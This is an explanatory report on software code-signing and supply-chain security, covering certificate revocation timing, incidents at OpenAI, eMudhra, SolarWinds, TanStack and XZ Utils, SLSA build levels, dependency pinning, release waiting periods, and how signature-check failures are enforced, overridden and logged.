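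| File | Revoked from January 2 | Revoked from March 10 | Revoked from May 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, January 15 | Blocked | Runs | Runs |
| Malware, March 20 | Blocked | Blocked | Runs |
| Version 2, April 5 | Blocked | Blocked | Runs |
| Malware, May 20 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

March 10 is the best revocation date. It blocks both pieces of malware and only one genuine release, which the company can sign again with its new key. But the company may not know when the theft happened. If investigators have found only the March 20 malware and choose that date, a file that the thief signed on March 12 will still run. Revoking from the issue date, called hard revocation, avoids this risk but blocks everything the company signed with the certificate. None of these dates blocks anything before May 14, or on a machine that has not received the revocation.

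Kotzias, Matic and colleagues (2015) proposed hard revocation after finding that timestamped malware could pass verification even after the authority revoked its certificate. It has since become more common. Authorities had used it for 17% of revoked certificates in the 2018 study, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, found it in 70% of 1,354 cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the newer study counted only certificates that had signed malicious files. Even among these, authorities set the revocation date too late for 24% of the certificates, which left 2,792 malicious files valid.

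### OpenAI's exposed Mac certificate

In spring 2026, OpenAI had to decide how quickly to revoke a signing certificate without knowing for certain whether anyone had stolen its private key. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), on March 31 an automated job that helped sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran axios 1.14.1, one of two malicious releases of that library. The job had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser, and the Codex coding app and command-line tool. OpenAI's posts use "certificate" loosely, since the certificate is public and the danger was that someone had copied the matching private key.

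OpenAI treated the certificate as compromised, although it concluded that the malware had probably not taken it. It based this conclusion on when the malware ran, when the job received the certificate, and the order of the job's steps. Presumably the malware finished running before the job received the certificate, but OpenAI did not publish the times, so outsiders cannot check.

The company traced the incident to two mistakes in the job's settings. The job identified code by a floating tag, a name that someone can later point at different code, instead of by the hash of an exact version. It also had no minimum release age, a setting that makes an installer wait before accepting a newly released package. The malicious versions were online for only a few hours, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*, so a one-day wait would have kept them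 out.

On April 10, OpenAI announced that it had replaced the certificate and released new versions of its Mac apps. It planned to revoke the old certificate on May 8, more than five weeks after the malware ran.

### How notarization limited misuse

OpenAI could wait because macOS checks more than an app's signature. Before releasing a Mac app outside Apple's store, a developer normally sends the signed app to Apple for notarization. Apple scans it for malware and, if it finds none, records its approval. When a user first opens a downloaded app, macOS checks for that approval and by default blocks the app if it is missing.

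OpenAI worked with Apple to stop new notarizations under the old certificate. Apps that were already notarized stayed that way, but a thief could not get anything new notarized. This worked much like a revocation date, without blocking any of OpenAI's own releases.

The signing job had also held OpenAI's notarization credentials. Before the block, a thief with both the key and the credentials could have submitted malware to Apple as OpenAI, and Apple's scan might have missed it. OpenAI therefore reviewed everything notarized with the certificate and found nothing unexpected. Victims of key theft normally have no record of what the thief has signed, so most can't get evidence this strong that their key wasn't misused.

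Notarization still left some risk, because a user can choose to open a blocked app. OpenAI warned people not to install its apps from emails, advertisements or file-sharing links.

Immediate revocation could have blocked new downloads and first launches of genuine apps signed with the old certificate. OpenAI delayed revocation to give users time to update from inside the apps, and promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw signs of misuse.

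### A second exposure five weeks later

On May 13, five days after the first revocation date, OpenAI announced that it was replacing certificates again. *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) explains that malware from compromised TanStack packages had infected two employees' devices. The attackers used the employees' access to reach some of OpenAI's internal code repositories and stole what the company called "limited credential material". Those repositories contained signing certificates for iOS, macOS and Windows and, according to the post's question-and-answer section, Android.

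OpenAI did not say whether the stolen material included signing keys. It found no malware signed with its certificates and no misuse of the stolen credentials. Still, this exposure was more serious than the first because the attackers had definitely stolen credentials from places where OpenAI stored keys.

After the axios incident, OpenAI had begun to introduce, in stages, a minimum release age for packages and software that checks where new packages come from. OpenAI said the attack succeeded because the two devices did not yet have the settings that would have blocked the malicious package. Keeping signing keys in code repositories also contributed, since the attackers could not have copied a key held in secure hardware.

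| | Axios incident | TanStack incident |
|---|---|---|
| Where the malware ran | A job that signed Mac apps | Two employees' devices |
| Platforms whose keys were exposed | macOS | macOS, iOS, Windows and Android |
| OpenAI's finding on theft | Theft of the certificate was unlikely | Attackers stole some credentials |
| Public announcement | April 10 | May 13 |
| Date set for macOS revocation | May 8 | June 12 |

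OpenAI again stopped new notarizations and gave Mac users about a month to update. Windows and iOS users did not have to do anything.

Judging by the version numbers, OpenAI appears to have had to replace its certificate twice. In April it listed ChatGPT Desktop 1.2026.051 as the earliest version with the new certificate, but in May it listed the later version 1.2026.118 as the last with the outdated one. Users who updated promptly in April would therefore have had to update again.

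The second deadline did not change. *ChatGPT sur Mac* (Onizuka, 2026) reported on June 12 that the app would stop working that night for users who had not updated. OpenAI's posts are less clear about whether installed apps would stop working, because they mention a block on "launches" in one place and only on "first-time launches" in another.

OpenAI told companies that restrict which apps their Macs can run to update any policy that listed the certificate's fingerprint (its hash). It said its Team ID, the identifier Apple gives each developer, had not changed. Policies based on the Team ID kept working through both replacements, but they also accepted the exposed certificate until Apple blocked it. A company that listed the fingerprint could remove the old certificate without waiting for Apple.

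### Fast and slow revocation

Delaying revocation keeps legitimate software working but gives a thief more time to use a stolen key. OpenAI's month-long delays were reasonable because Apple was already refusing to notarize new files signed with the exposed keys. Without notarization, a thief could have spent that month distributing malware that users' computers accepted as OpenAI's.

Publishers with certificates from public authorities may have little time to replace an exposed key. Industry rules require the authority to revoke the certificate within 24 hours of a confirmed key compromise, according to the consultancy Encryption Consulting. Apple issues its own certificates to Mac developers and can coordinate revocation with them.

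A company that signs components only for its own servers can move faster than OpenAI could, because it controls both the files and the machines that check them. It can do this in four steps:

1. Sign every component in use with a new key, after checking each one against a trusted record of its hash.
2. Add the new key to the policy on every machine.
3. Confirm that the machines can load the newly signed files.
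4. Remove the old key from the policy.

If the company removes the old key first, a server that restarts in the middle of the change will not load its model. In an emergency, the company can instead list the hashes of its genuine files and reject everything else signed with the old key. This blocks the thief's files whatever their dates, while the listed files keep working. It is practical for a company with a few dozen models and server versions, but much harder for one with years of software releases on customers' computers.

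### How often authorities revoke certificates

The choice of date matters only if someone reports the abuse and the authority acts on it. In 2017, Kim and colleagues measured how long revocation took for 254 revoked certificates that had signed malware, counting from the day the first malicious file appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. Half of the certificates took more than 38 days to revoke. The average was 171 days because a few took years. The rules at the time generally gave authorities seven days to revoke a certificate after someone alerted them.

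Certificates used to sign Windows malware often aren't revoked. Zhao and colleagues examined 11,797 such certificates issued by public certificate authorities and found that the authorities had revoked 17.6% of them. A 2017 study found that 24% had been revoked, but it covered only 111 certificates, so the difference doesn't show that revocation has become less common. Of 228,206 malware files signed with the certificates in the newer study, 91,346 still passed the checks in Microsoft's signature verification tool, including the one for revocation.

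Authorities mostly wait for reports and probably never received one in many of the other 82% of cases, so the lack of revocation does not mean that they refused to act. Victims often don't notice the theft either. In 78% of the cases that Zhao and colleagues classified as key theft, someone kept signing harmless software with the certificate afterward, which suggests that its owner was still using it.

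Sometimes a certificate authority can no longer revoke a certificate. Windows only accepts revocation information signed with the same intermediate key that certified the publisher. When the intermediate certificate expires, the authority may have to destroy that key. It then cannot add anything to its revocation list, but signatures on malware timestamped before the expiry remain valid. Zhao and colleagues call certificates that can't be revoked for this reason "ghost certificates" and found that 39% of 9,725 abused, unrevoked certificates met the conditions. A major authority confirmed that it could not revoke one of them for this reason. The researchers recommend that Windows accept revocation information signed with a separate key, which authorities could renew.

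Revocation can also fail to stop a persistent attacker. After Sectigo, a large certificate authority, revoked two certificates used for malware, the same attacker got 16 more from it under fake identities. Sectigo eventually revoked seven of those.

### The eMudhra keys

A larger incident occurred in October 2026, when someone obtained the private keys of eight intermediate authorities belonging to the Indian company eMudhra. The person, identified only as Wayne, proved this by signing the same message with each key and sending the results to browser and operating system makers on October 17. *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that the keys were weak. One was the number four instead of a random 384-bit number, so anyone could have worked it out from the public key.

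According to *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* (Kumar, 2026), six of the certificate authorities certified websites and two certified code signers. An attacker with the key of either code-signing authority could have posed as any publisher to machines that trusted eMudhra.

*eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Jackson, 2026) lists when the main software makers blocked the certificates. *Compromised eMudhra certificates, an update* (hoakley, 2026) also covers the later fixes for curl, a command-line download tool that comes with macOS.

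| Software | When the fix arrived |
|---|---|
| Firefox and Chrome | October 17 |
| Apple's built-in certificate checks | October 19 |
| Microsoft's certificate checks | October 20 |
| curl on macOS 15, 26 and 27 | November 9 |
| curl on macOS 10.15 to 14 | November 20 |
| curl on older versions | When the user edits a file by hand |

The first three could block the certificates within days because their makers send revocation information directly to users. Curl on the Mac, like many developer tools, reads a fixed list of trusted authorities and doesn't check for revocations, so it kept trusting the compromised authorities until someone changed the list.

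Servers often use such tools to download packages and model weights. Python's widely used list of trusted authorities, certifi, had a fix by October 19, but a container image built before then keeps the old list until someone rebuilds the image. An attacker who could intercept that container's connection might be able to impersonate a model hub. If the container also checked the model developer's signature against a pinned key, it would reject an altered model, because the attacker could not use eMudhra's keys to sign it.

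iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported in November that the revoked certificates had been public for about 18 months before the discovery, and that eight more eMudhra authorities had lost their certificates.

### Short-lived certificates

Revocation is slow and unreliable, so another approach is to issue certificates that expire before a thief can make much use of them. *Understanding the New Code-Signing Certificate Validity Change* (Coclin, 2025) describes the 460-day limit on certificate validity, which took effect in March 2026, as part of an effort to encourage automation.

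Suppose a company makes 40 releases a year and keeps each certificate for its maximum life. A thief who steals the key at a random moment will have, on average, half of that life left to sign files. The last column shows how many genuine releases a hard revocation would block at the end of the certificate's life.

| Certificate | Average time left for a thief | Releases that hard revocation would block |
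|---|---|---|
| 39 months, the old limit | About 20 months | 130 |
| 460 days, the current limit | About 8 months | 50 |
| 10 minutes, with keyless signing | 5 minutes | 1 |

Eight months still gives attackers plenty of time to use a stolen key. Zhao and colleagues found that malware signed with stolen keys went undetected on VirusTotal for an average of 66 days after signing. The new limit will also do little against attackers who apply for certificates under false identities, because 84% of their certificates already lasted about a year, compared with 29% of those used for harmless software. One-year certificates are cheaper, which suits attackers who expect to lose them.

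Signing fewer releases with each certificate may matter more than shortening the certificate's life. If each certificate covers only one file, rejecting that certificate does not affect any other release, so the company no longer has to choose between blocking malware and keeping its software running.

Keyless signing uses certificates that expire after ten minutes, but expiry doesn't cancel signatures already made. If an attacker takes over a build pipeline and signs a malicious model, the signature remains valid because the signing log's timestamp shows that it was made before the certificate expired. The attacker can also get a new certificate for the next file. The company has to regain control of the pipeline, then block the malicious model's hash or reject everything the pipeline signed during the break-in.

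## Malicious code that carries a valid signature

An attacker who can change a component before its publisher signs it doesn't need the signing key. The publisher signs the altered file as part of an ordinary release, so the signature is genuine and comes from the expected signer. The 2020 attack on SolarWinds made this danger well known. In October 2026, LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed the malicious version 1.107.0 this way, whereas the attackers in March had uploaded their versions with a stolen token.

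### SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. Attackers broke into the company's systems and put a tool called Sunspot on the machines that built Orion. As Krebs on Security (2021) reported, Sunspot waited until the build opened certain source files, then swapped in altered copies before the compiler read them. The attackers tried this with test code in October 2019, and by February 2020 they were using it to add a backdoor called Sunburst. SolarWinds signed the finished program and sent it to customers as a normal update.

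FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, the report that made the attack public, identified the infected file as a component with SolarWinds' own digital signature. A customer who checked that signature would have seen nothing wrong. Reading the source code would not have revealed the malicious code either, because SolarWinds found that the attackers had altered the code only during the build, leaving the source repository unchanged.

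Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers downloaded an infected version, but the company later estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers without internet access. The attackers seem to have picked their targets from the rest.

SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and compares the results, so an attacker would have to make the same change in all three to go undetected. Debian's independent rebuilders also compare separate builds, but outsiders can't repeat SolarWinds' comparison.

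### Provenance and the SLSA levels

SolarWinds' signature showed who had released Orion but not how the company had built it. Provenance, a signed record of a component's source and of where and how it was built, supplies some of that information. For the inference server, the record might list the file's hash, the build service, the source repository, the commit, and the workflow file the service followed.

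How much the record is worth depends on who creates it and whether the build can interfere with it. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades build systems on this. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels:

| Build level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Provenance exists, signed or unsigned | Against mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the provenance | Against tampering after the build |
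| 3 | The platform also isolates builds and protects its signing secrets | Against tampering during the build |

At Level 2, an attacker who uploads a package from a laptop cannot easily produce a provenance record that names the project's real repository and build service. But malicious code that gets into the build may be able to use the project's identity or affect later builds. A Level 3 platform has to prevent both by keeping the secrets that sign the provenance out of reach of the build steps a developer writes, and by stopping one run from influencing another, even within the same project.

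SLSA uses SolarWinds as its example of an attack on the build process. It claims only that its higher levels would make such an attack harder, which is reasonable because someone who takes over the build platform may be able to turn off its isolation.

*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) checked the latest releases in four large registries, including npm and PyPI, and found signed provenance for only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Provenance is more common among widely used packages. In Santos-Grueiro's samples of regularly updated npm packages, 51.4% of the popular ones had it. A company that required provenance for every package would still have to make many exceptions or give up many of its dependencies.

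### How outside code got into TanStack's releases

On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within about six minutes, all with valid provenance. TanStack's *Postmortem*, by the project's founder, Tanner Linsley, describes three boundaries that should have kept the attacker out:

1. Outside code ran with the project's rights. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project. TanStack had an automatic job that built proposed changes to measure their effect on the size of its libraries, and the job ran inside the project's trusted environment. It therefore ran the attacker's code before anyone had approved the change.
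2. A shared cache carried that code into the release job. Build jobs keep downloaded packages in a cache so that later jobs can start faster. The developer who set up the measuring job had tried to give it read-only access, but that restriction didn't cover the cache. The attacker's code left altered files there, and the attacker then withdrew the proposed change.
3. The release job's identity published the packages. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job restored the altered files from the cache and ran them. Under trusted publishing, the job could get a short-lived token that npm would accept, and the attacker's code used that token to upload packages directly.

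The attacker did not need a maintainer's password or a stored npm token. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that the attacker did not modify the publishing workflow either. The provenance correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and its main branch. A machine configured to require exactly that identity would still have accepted all 84 versions.

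According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*, one job could publish so many packages because trusted publishing covered all of them, a risk developers raised after the attack.

The malicious code broke TanStack's tests, so both release runs failed and the workflow skipped its normal publishing step. Linsley considers this lucky, because a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. An outside researcher reported the packages about half an hour after the first upload. TanStack's own systems had raised no alert. The project couldn't remove most of the packages itself, because npm doesn't let a publisher withdraw a package that others depend on. It had to ask npm's security team, which left the files available for longer.

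### The spread to Mistral and other AI packages

The malware ran when someone installed an affected package. It stole passwords and cloud credentials, looked for other packages the victim maintained, and tried to publish infected versions of them. By the next day, at least 169 packages on npm and PyPI were affected, according to *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026). They included packages from Mistral AI, a French model developer, and Guardrails AI, which makes software for checking model outputs.

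Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traces the company's infected releases to a developer's device. The attacker published nine malicious versions of Mistral's JavaScript packages and one of its Python package, which developers use to call the company's models. The JavaScript versions did not work because they referred to a missing file. The Python version, 2.4.6, worked on Linux and collected credentials as soon as a program loaded it. It was available for about three hours. PyPI then quarantined the whole Mistral project, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*.

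GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026) notes that Mistral's repository had no commit, version tag or release run for version 2.4.6 of its Python package, and that the upload to PyPI bypassed the project's trusted publishing pipeline. A machine that accepted only releases with provenance from that pipeline would have rejected it. But a provenance check could not have stopped the TanStack releases that started the outbreak.

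The outbreak also reached companies that only used the packages. It exposed signing certificates at OpenAI and led to a ransom incident at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intruders entered the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

Attacks through a project's own pipeline are still a small share of the total. Santos-Grueiro counted 4,229 malicious npm versions between April 2023 and September 2026, and attackers published 119 of them, or about 3%, through the project's own trusted publisher. TanStack presumably accounts for most of those 119. In 2024, two malicious releases of Ultralytics, an image recognition library, also came through the project's own workflow, and the attacker uploaded two more with a token that nobody had revoked.

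### Whether the attack defeated Level 3

NewMaxx called the malware an "SLSA-Attested npm Worm", and several reports claimed that the TanStack packages had valid SLSA Level 3 provenance. If so, the highest build level would have failed to stop the kind of attack it is supposed to prevent.

The SLSA project replied that the packages had never met Level 3, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Its Level 3 rules forbid a build from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses, reaching the platform's secrets, or changing the environment of a later build. The project said that the TanStack attack violated all three rules and that a platform that enforced them would have blocked the poisoned cache.

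The project has an interest in defending its own framework, but it is right about this. Level 3 already required isolation, and TanStack's builds shared a cache with code from strangers. A valid signature on provenance doesn't establish the level of the platform that produced it. Somebody has to examine the platform, and users then have to decide which platforms to trust at which level.

To reach Level 3 on GitHub, developers have to run their builds through a shared, reusable workflow instead of writing their own. This gives attackers fewer ways to tamper with a build, but users then depend on whoever controls the shared workflow.

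GitHub has since closed the path that the TanStack attacker used. It announced in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (June 26, 2026) that jobs outsiders can start may read the main branch's cache but no longer write to it. Jobs that start on a schedule or when a maintainer adds code can still write to it. If such a job installs a malicious dependency, it could presumably still leave altered files for a release job to pick up. The change does not bring ordinary GitHub builds up to Level 3.

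### What an isolated build still signs

Even a perfectly isolated builder builds and signs whatever source code it receives. In 2024, an attacker released two versions of XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, with a backdoor. The attacker had spent years winning the maintainer's trust and was by then also a maintainer, authorized to make releases. Part of the backdoor was missing from the public repository, so building from that source would have left the backdoor inactive. But the attacker could have tried to add the missing part to the repository, and if that had succeeded, an isolated builder would have compiled it and issued accurate provenance.

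A project's original maintainer can also release harmful code. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of colors, faker and node-ipc, three npm packages whose maintainers released destructive updates in protest. SLSA explicitly excludes publishers who intend harm from its scope.

Malicious code can also enter through dependencies, because an SLSA level applies to one component and not to the packages inside it. Suppose the company with the inference server had built a container image on May 12 and its isolated builder had downloaded Mistral's version 2.4.6. The provenance would have been accurate and the company's signature genuine, but the image would have contained the malware.

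The following table compares how four controls might have fared against the three attacks.

| Control | SolarWinds | TanStack | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every source change by two people | No help | No help | Might have caught it |
| Isolated builds | Would have made it harder | Would have stopped it | Would have forced the attacker to change the public source |
| Independent rebuilding | Would have exposed it | Would have exposed it | Would have exposed part of it |
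| One-week wait before updating | No help | Would probably have avoided it | No help |

### Source review and AI-written code

Code review did not catch the malicious code in the first two cases because that code never became part of the approved source. Review matters more when an attacker tries to get code accepted. SLSA dropped its requirements for source code in version 1.0 and restored them in version 1.2, which it opened for public comment in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). Version 1.2's new Source Track defines signed records of how each change entered a repository, including who was involved and whether the required reviews took place. Software can check these records along with the build's provenance.

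The highest source level in SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to review every change to a protected branch. This would stop a rogue maintainer, or someone who has stolen one maintainer's account, from adding code alone. Many open-source packages cannot meet the requirement because they have only one active maintainer. Even when two people approve a change, the record doesn't show how carefully they read it.

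AI agents add to the work of reviewers. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi (2026) examined more than 33,000 changes that agents had proposed to software projects, 675 of which concerned security. The agents repeatedly introduced a few kinds of weakness, such as injection flaws, which let an attacker disguise commands to a program as ordinary input. Reviewers accepted many of the flawed changes and often rejected others for reasons unrelated to security, such as inactivity or missing tests.

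Reviewers do seem somewhat cautious about this kind of work. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that they accepted agents' security-related changes less often than agents' other changes, and took longer to review them. Neither study was about deliberate attacks, but if reviewers miss accidental injection flaws, they will probably miss some that an attacker has planted and disguised as mistakes. Once a project accepts such a change, its pipeline signs the release containing it like any other.

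The author's name on a commit doesn't help reviewers decide how closely to inspect it, because Git lets anyone enter any name. The TanStack attacker attributed the malicious commit to "claude", with an invented email address, though Anthropic's Claude had nothing to do with it.

### Pinned dependencies and scanning

A project can pin a dependency by recording its exact version and hash, usually in a lockfile. The installer then rejects any other file, so a new malicious release cannot enter the project until someone updates the pin. Build tools need to be pinned too. TanStack had used floating references for some of its build steps, as OpenAI did in the job that signed its Mac apps. TanStack has since pinned all of its references to fixed commits and turned off its caches, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*.

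Pinning only postpones the decision whether to trust a new version, because projects have to update eventually to get security fixes. Many leave this to a program such as Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Tanaka and colleagues cite earlier research in which 56.2% of the update schedules in Dependabot settings were daily, and other automation accepted about 8% of its proposals. A project that checks daily and accepts updates automatically can pin a malicious version within a day of its release, without anyone having looked at it. The pin then keeps that version in place, which is why Mistral AI told users to search their lockfiles, caches and container images for the bad versions.

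A scanner can find malicious code regardless of who signed it. The software company Appwrite cites the security firm Socket, whose AI scanner, by Socket's own account, caught all the malicious TanStack releases no more than six minutes after they appeared. Automated builds can still install a package within that time.

Scanners can only estimate whether a package is malicious. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) points out that malicious and harmless packages use the same system functions, for example to send data over the internet or start another program. An AI library that reads an access key and contacts a server may be calling a model or stealing the key.

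False alarms can still be manageable. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a 37-day trial on 91,949 PyPI packages, in which a detector found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised two false alarms per day. In a second trial, the detector was made far more sensitive and monitored 1,596 packages that a large company used. It still averaged only 1.24 false alarms a day because it had fewer packages to check. These figures don't measure how much malware the detector missed.

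### Waiting before using a new release

A company that waits before installing a release gives scanners and researchers time to examine it. In the stolen-credential attacks that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, a one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. Waiting should also work against a hijacked pipeline, since it depends on the release's age and not on its signature.

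Renovate, another update tool, added a waiting period in 2019, well before the recent attacks, because npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break the builds of anyone who had already adopted it. Dependabot added one in July 2025, mainly for security. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular GitHub projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 (9%) had tried the new setting by the end of April 2026, most commonly with a seven-day wait. Many projects turned it on because an automated security checker had warned them that it was missing, which suggests that defaults and reminders affect adoption more than persuasion does.

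Since version 11, the package installer pnpm has by default waited until a release is one day old before installing it. It still installs a newer release if no older one fits the request, but in recent versions this exception doesn't apply when users set the waiting period themselves.

Malware can still be discovered if everybody waits before using new releases in production, because outside researchers and scanning companies can examine the releases without doing so. An outside researcher and a scanning company spotted the malicious TanStack packages soon after publication.

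Waiting before installing new releases does not catch malware that stays hidden for longer than the wait. SolarWinds' customers ran the backdoor for months, and the XZ Utils backdoor went unnoticed for about five weeks. A longer wait would catch a few more cases but leave known flaws open for longer. A company therefore needs a way to let urgent fixes through early, but only after someone has compared them with the public source, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

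## Responding to failed checks and unexpected signatures

The argument for code signing also assumes that a failed check stops a component from loading and that somebody notices the failure. But administrators can set many verification tools to log a failure and load the file anyway, and staff may mistake a real attack for another false alarm because so many failures have harmless causes.

### Four kinds of failure

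When a machine rejects a component, it has run into one of four problems:

| Problem | Harmless causes | What an attacker may have done |
|---|---|---|
| The content has changed | An incomplete download, a failing disk, or a tool that edited a settings file after signing | Replaced or edited the file |
| There is no signature | A hotfix released in a hurry, a file that the machine generated itself, or a copy made without its signature file | Deleted the signature, or added a new file |
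| The policy does not accept the signer | A publisher's new key, an expired certificate, or a test build in the wrong place | Signed the file with their own key |
| The machine could not finish the check | A network outage, or a verifier that ran out of memory | Blocked the connection or crashed the verifier |

Careful publishers can also cause signature checks to fail. The Linux distribution openEuler changed its signing certificates between updates of its 22.03 version. According to openEuler's *Common Issues and Solutions*, a machine with an older kernel may reject packages from a later update because it lacks the newer certificate. Microsoft signs most of its files, but Windows compiles some code into new files on each device, and nobody can sign those in advance.

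A signature check can also fail because the program running it has too little memory. In the KServe tests described earlier, the program that downloads models ran out of memory on the 140-gigabyte model until Kliukovkin quadrupled its memory limit. If that program had also been checking signatures, as he proposes, the check would have failed each time.

The four problems need different responses, but the logs don't always show which one occurred. When IMA, the Linux kernel's file-checking system, requires a signature and finds none, it logs the cause as "IMA-signature-required". When a signature doesn't verify, IMA logs "invalid-signature". In a copy of the kernel's source code published by Google, this second message covers both an altered file and a file whose signer's public key is missing from the machine. To find out which it is, someone has to hash the file and compare the result with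 a trusted record.

A wrong hash can help identify the cause of a failed check. If a server downloads a model again and gets the right hash, the first download was probably corrupt. Random damage produces a different hash almost every time, so if 50 servers all get the same wrong hash, they have all received the same wrong file. It could be an attacker's copy, a damaged file in a shared cache, or a new release uploaded without updating the manifest.

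### Refusing to load or only warning

Most tools have an enforcing mode, which blocks any component that fails its check, and a warning mode, which logs the failure and loads the component anyway. Audit mode is the Windows name for the warning mode.

Enforcement has to cover all four problems. If the servers reject bad signatures but only warn about missing ones, an attacker who replaces the model in the company's storage can delete the signature file beside it, and the servers will load the altered model. A server that loads a model whenever it can't complete the check has the same weakness, because the attacker may be able to prevent the check from finishing.

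*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* proposes that KServe, in enforcing mode, refuse to start a model after any verifier error, including a missing signature or a crashed verifier. This lets an attacker who controls the storage block the service from starting, which Kliukovkin considers the correct trade-off. The policy adds little to the attacker's power, since the same attacker could stop the service by deleting the model.

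The disruption is greater when the check depends on an outside service, because one outage can block every server that tries to start during it. Servers already running are unaffected because the check happens at startup. A company can avoid the dependency by storing the necessary keys or certificates on its own systems, which the KServe proposal allows for clusters without internet access.

Some products are more lenient. Mirantis, which sells software for running private clouds, uses Sigstore's policy controller to check container images as Kubernetes admits them. According to *Container images signing and validation*, the Mirantis product only warns by default, and Mirantis does not recommend the experimental enforcing mode for production. If an unstable connection disrupts the checks, customers can turn the controller off. An attacker who could interfere with the connection might therefore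 get the customer's staff to disable the check. VMware documents policies in the same format but enforces them by default.

Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules*, which uses an older name for App Control, describes a Windows option called "Boot Audit on Failure". If an essential driver fails during startup, Windows puts the policy into audit mode so that the computer can start and an administrator can investigate. This is useful for a laptop in a distant office, but an attacker who can damage one such driver may be able to turn off enforcement for everything else the policy covers. A company with hundreds of interchangeable servers can leave the option off and rebuild any server that won't start.

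Strict enforcement can also unexpectedly block valid software. openEuler uses signed lists of file hashes. If a machine in enforcing mode tries to import a list with a bad signature, it rejects all further lists, even correctly signed ones, until an administrator restarts it, so one faulty package could block later installations.

### Moving from warnings to enforcement

A company that turned on enforcement everywhere at once would probably stop some of its own software. With certain rules, openEuler warns, enforcement can keep the service that saves diagnostic data after a crash from starting, and a missing certificate can keep the whole machine from starting. A gradual move is safer:

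1. Run all the checks in warning mode and record what enforcement would have blocked.
2. Fix the harmless causes by signing files, installing missing certificates and correcting policies.
3. Turn on enforcement for one group of services at a time.
4. Try to load a deliberately altered file, to confirm that the machines refuse it.
5. Set a date after which no service may remain in warning mode.

The last step matters because warning mode provides no protection by itself. The KServe proposal treats it as a stage with a time limit. It would show failed checks in the service's status and monitoring data, and let the company enforce checks one namespace at a time. A namespace is a section of a Kubernetes cluster, often belonging to one team. Only the cluster's administrators could change a namespace's setting, so a team could not return to warning mode on its own.

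Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* also supports a gradual move, but by default it checks only namespaces that have opted in, so a new namespace goes unchecked until someone adds the right label. Once most teams have switched, administrators can reverse the setting so that the controller checks every namespace except those they exclude. Within a checked namespace, the controller rejects images that match no policy, though Sigstore suggests having it only warn about them during the move.

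Enforcement can also stop working without anyone noticing. Control SI-6 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, which also contains the two signature controls, requires an organization to verify that the security functions it chooses work correctly, for example at startup or on a schedule, and to alert staff if they don't. Each week, the company could try to deploy a harmless file with one byte changed after signing, which would load only if the check were broken.

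### Emergency overrides

The company will eventually need to run something that fails its check. For example, the inference server may be crashing, and an engineer may have a fix but be unable to sign it because the signing service is down. Mirantis tells customers whose deployments are blocked to send it the untrusted file for inspection and switch to warning mode. Warning mode gets the service running again, but it also lets in every other untrusted image from Mirantis until someone turns it off.

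It is safer to approve only the hash of the one file. NIST's catalog has a model for this in SI-10(1), which covers manual overrides of a different check, on the data that users enter into a system. It limits the override to authorized people and requires an audit of its use. For the unsigned fix, the override could record:

- the exact hash of the file and the machines that may run it;
- the reason, and the names of the two people who approved it;
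- an expiry time, such as 24 hours later, by which someone must have signed the fix properly.

The approvers should not be able to edit this record. Someone should also review each override afterward.

### What to record

Each system keeps its own records of failed checks:

| Source | Record | Useful contents |
|---|---|---|
| Windows code-integrity log | Event 3077 for a blocked file, or 3076 for one that enforcement would have blocked | The file, the policy and a link to details of each signature |
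| Linux audit log | INTEGRITY_DATA | The file, the program that opened it, the user and the cause |
| Kubernetes admission controller | A denied request | The policy, the container and the image |
| Hardware security module or signing service | Every use of a signing key | The time, the login and the hash that it signed |

Microsoft's *Understanding App Control events* explains how to read the Windows records. Event 3089 describes a file's signatures, and a signature count of zero means the file is unsigned. Event 3033 often means the signature is revoked or has expired, although App Control blocks expired signatures only for certificates with a "lifetime signing" marking.

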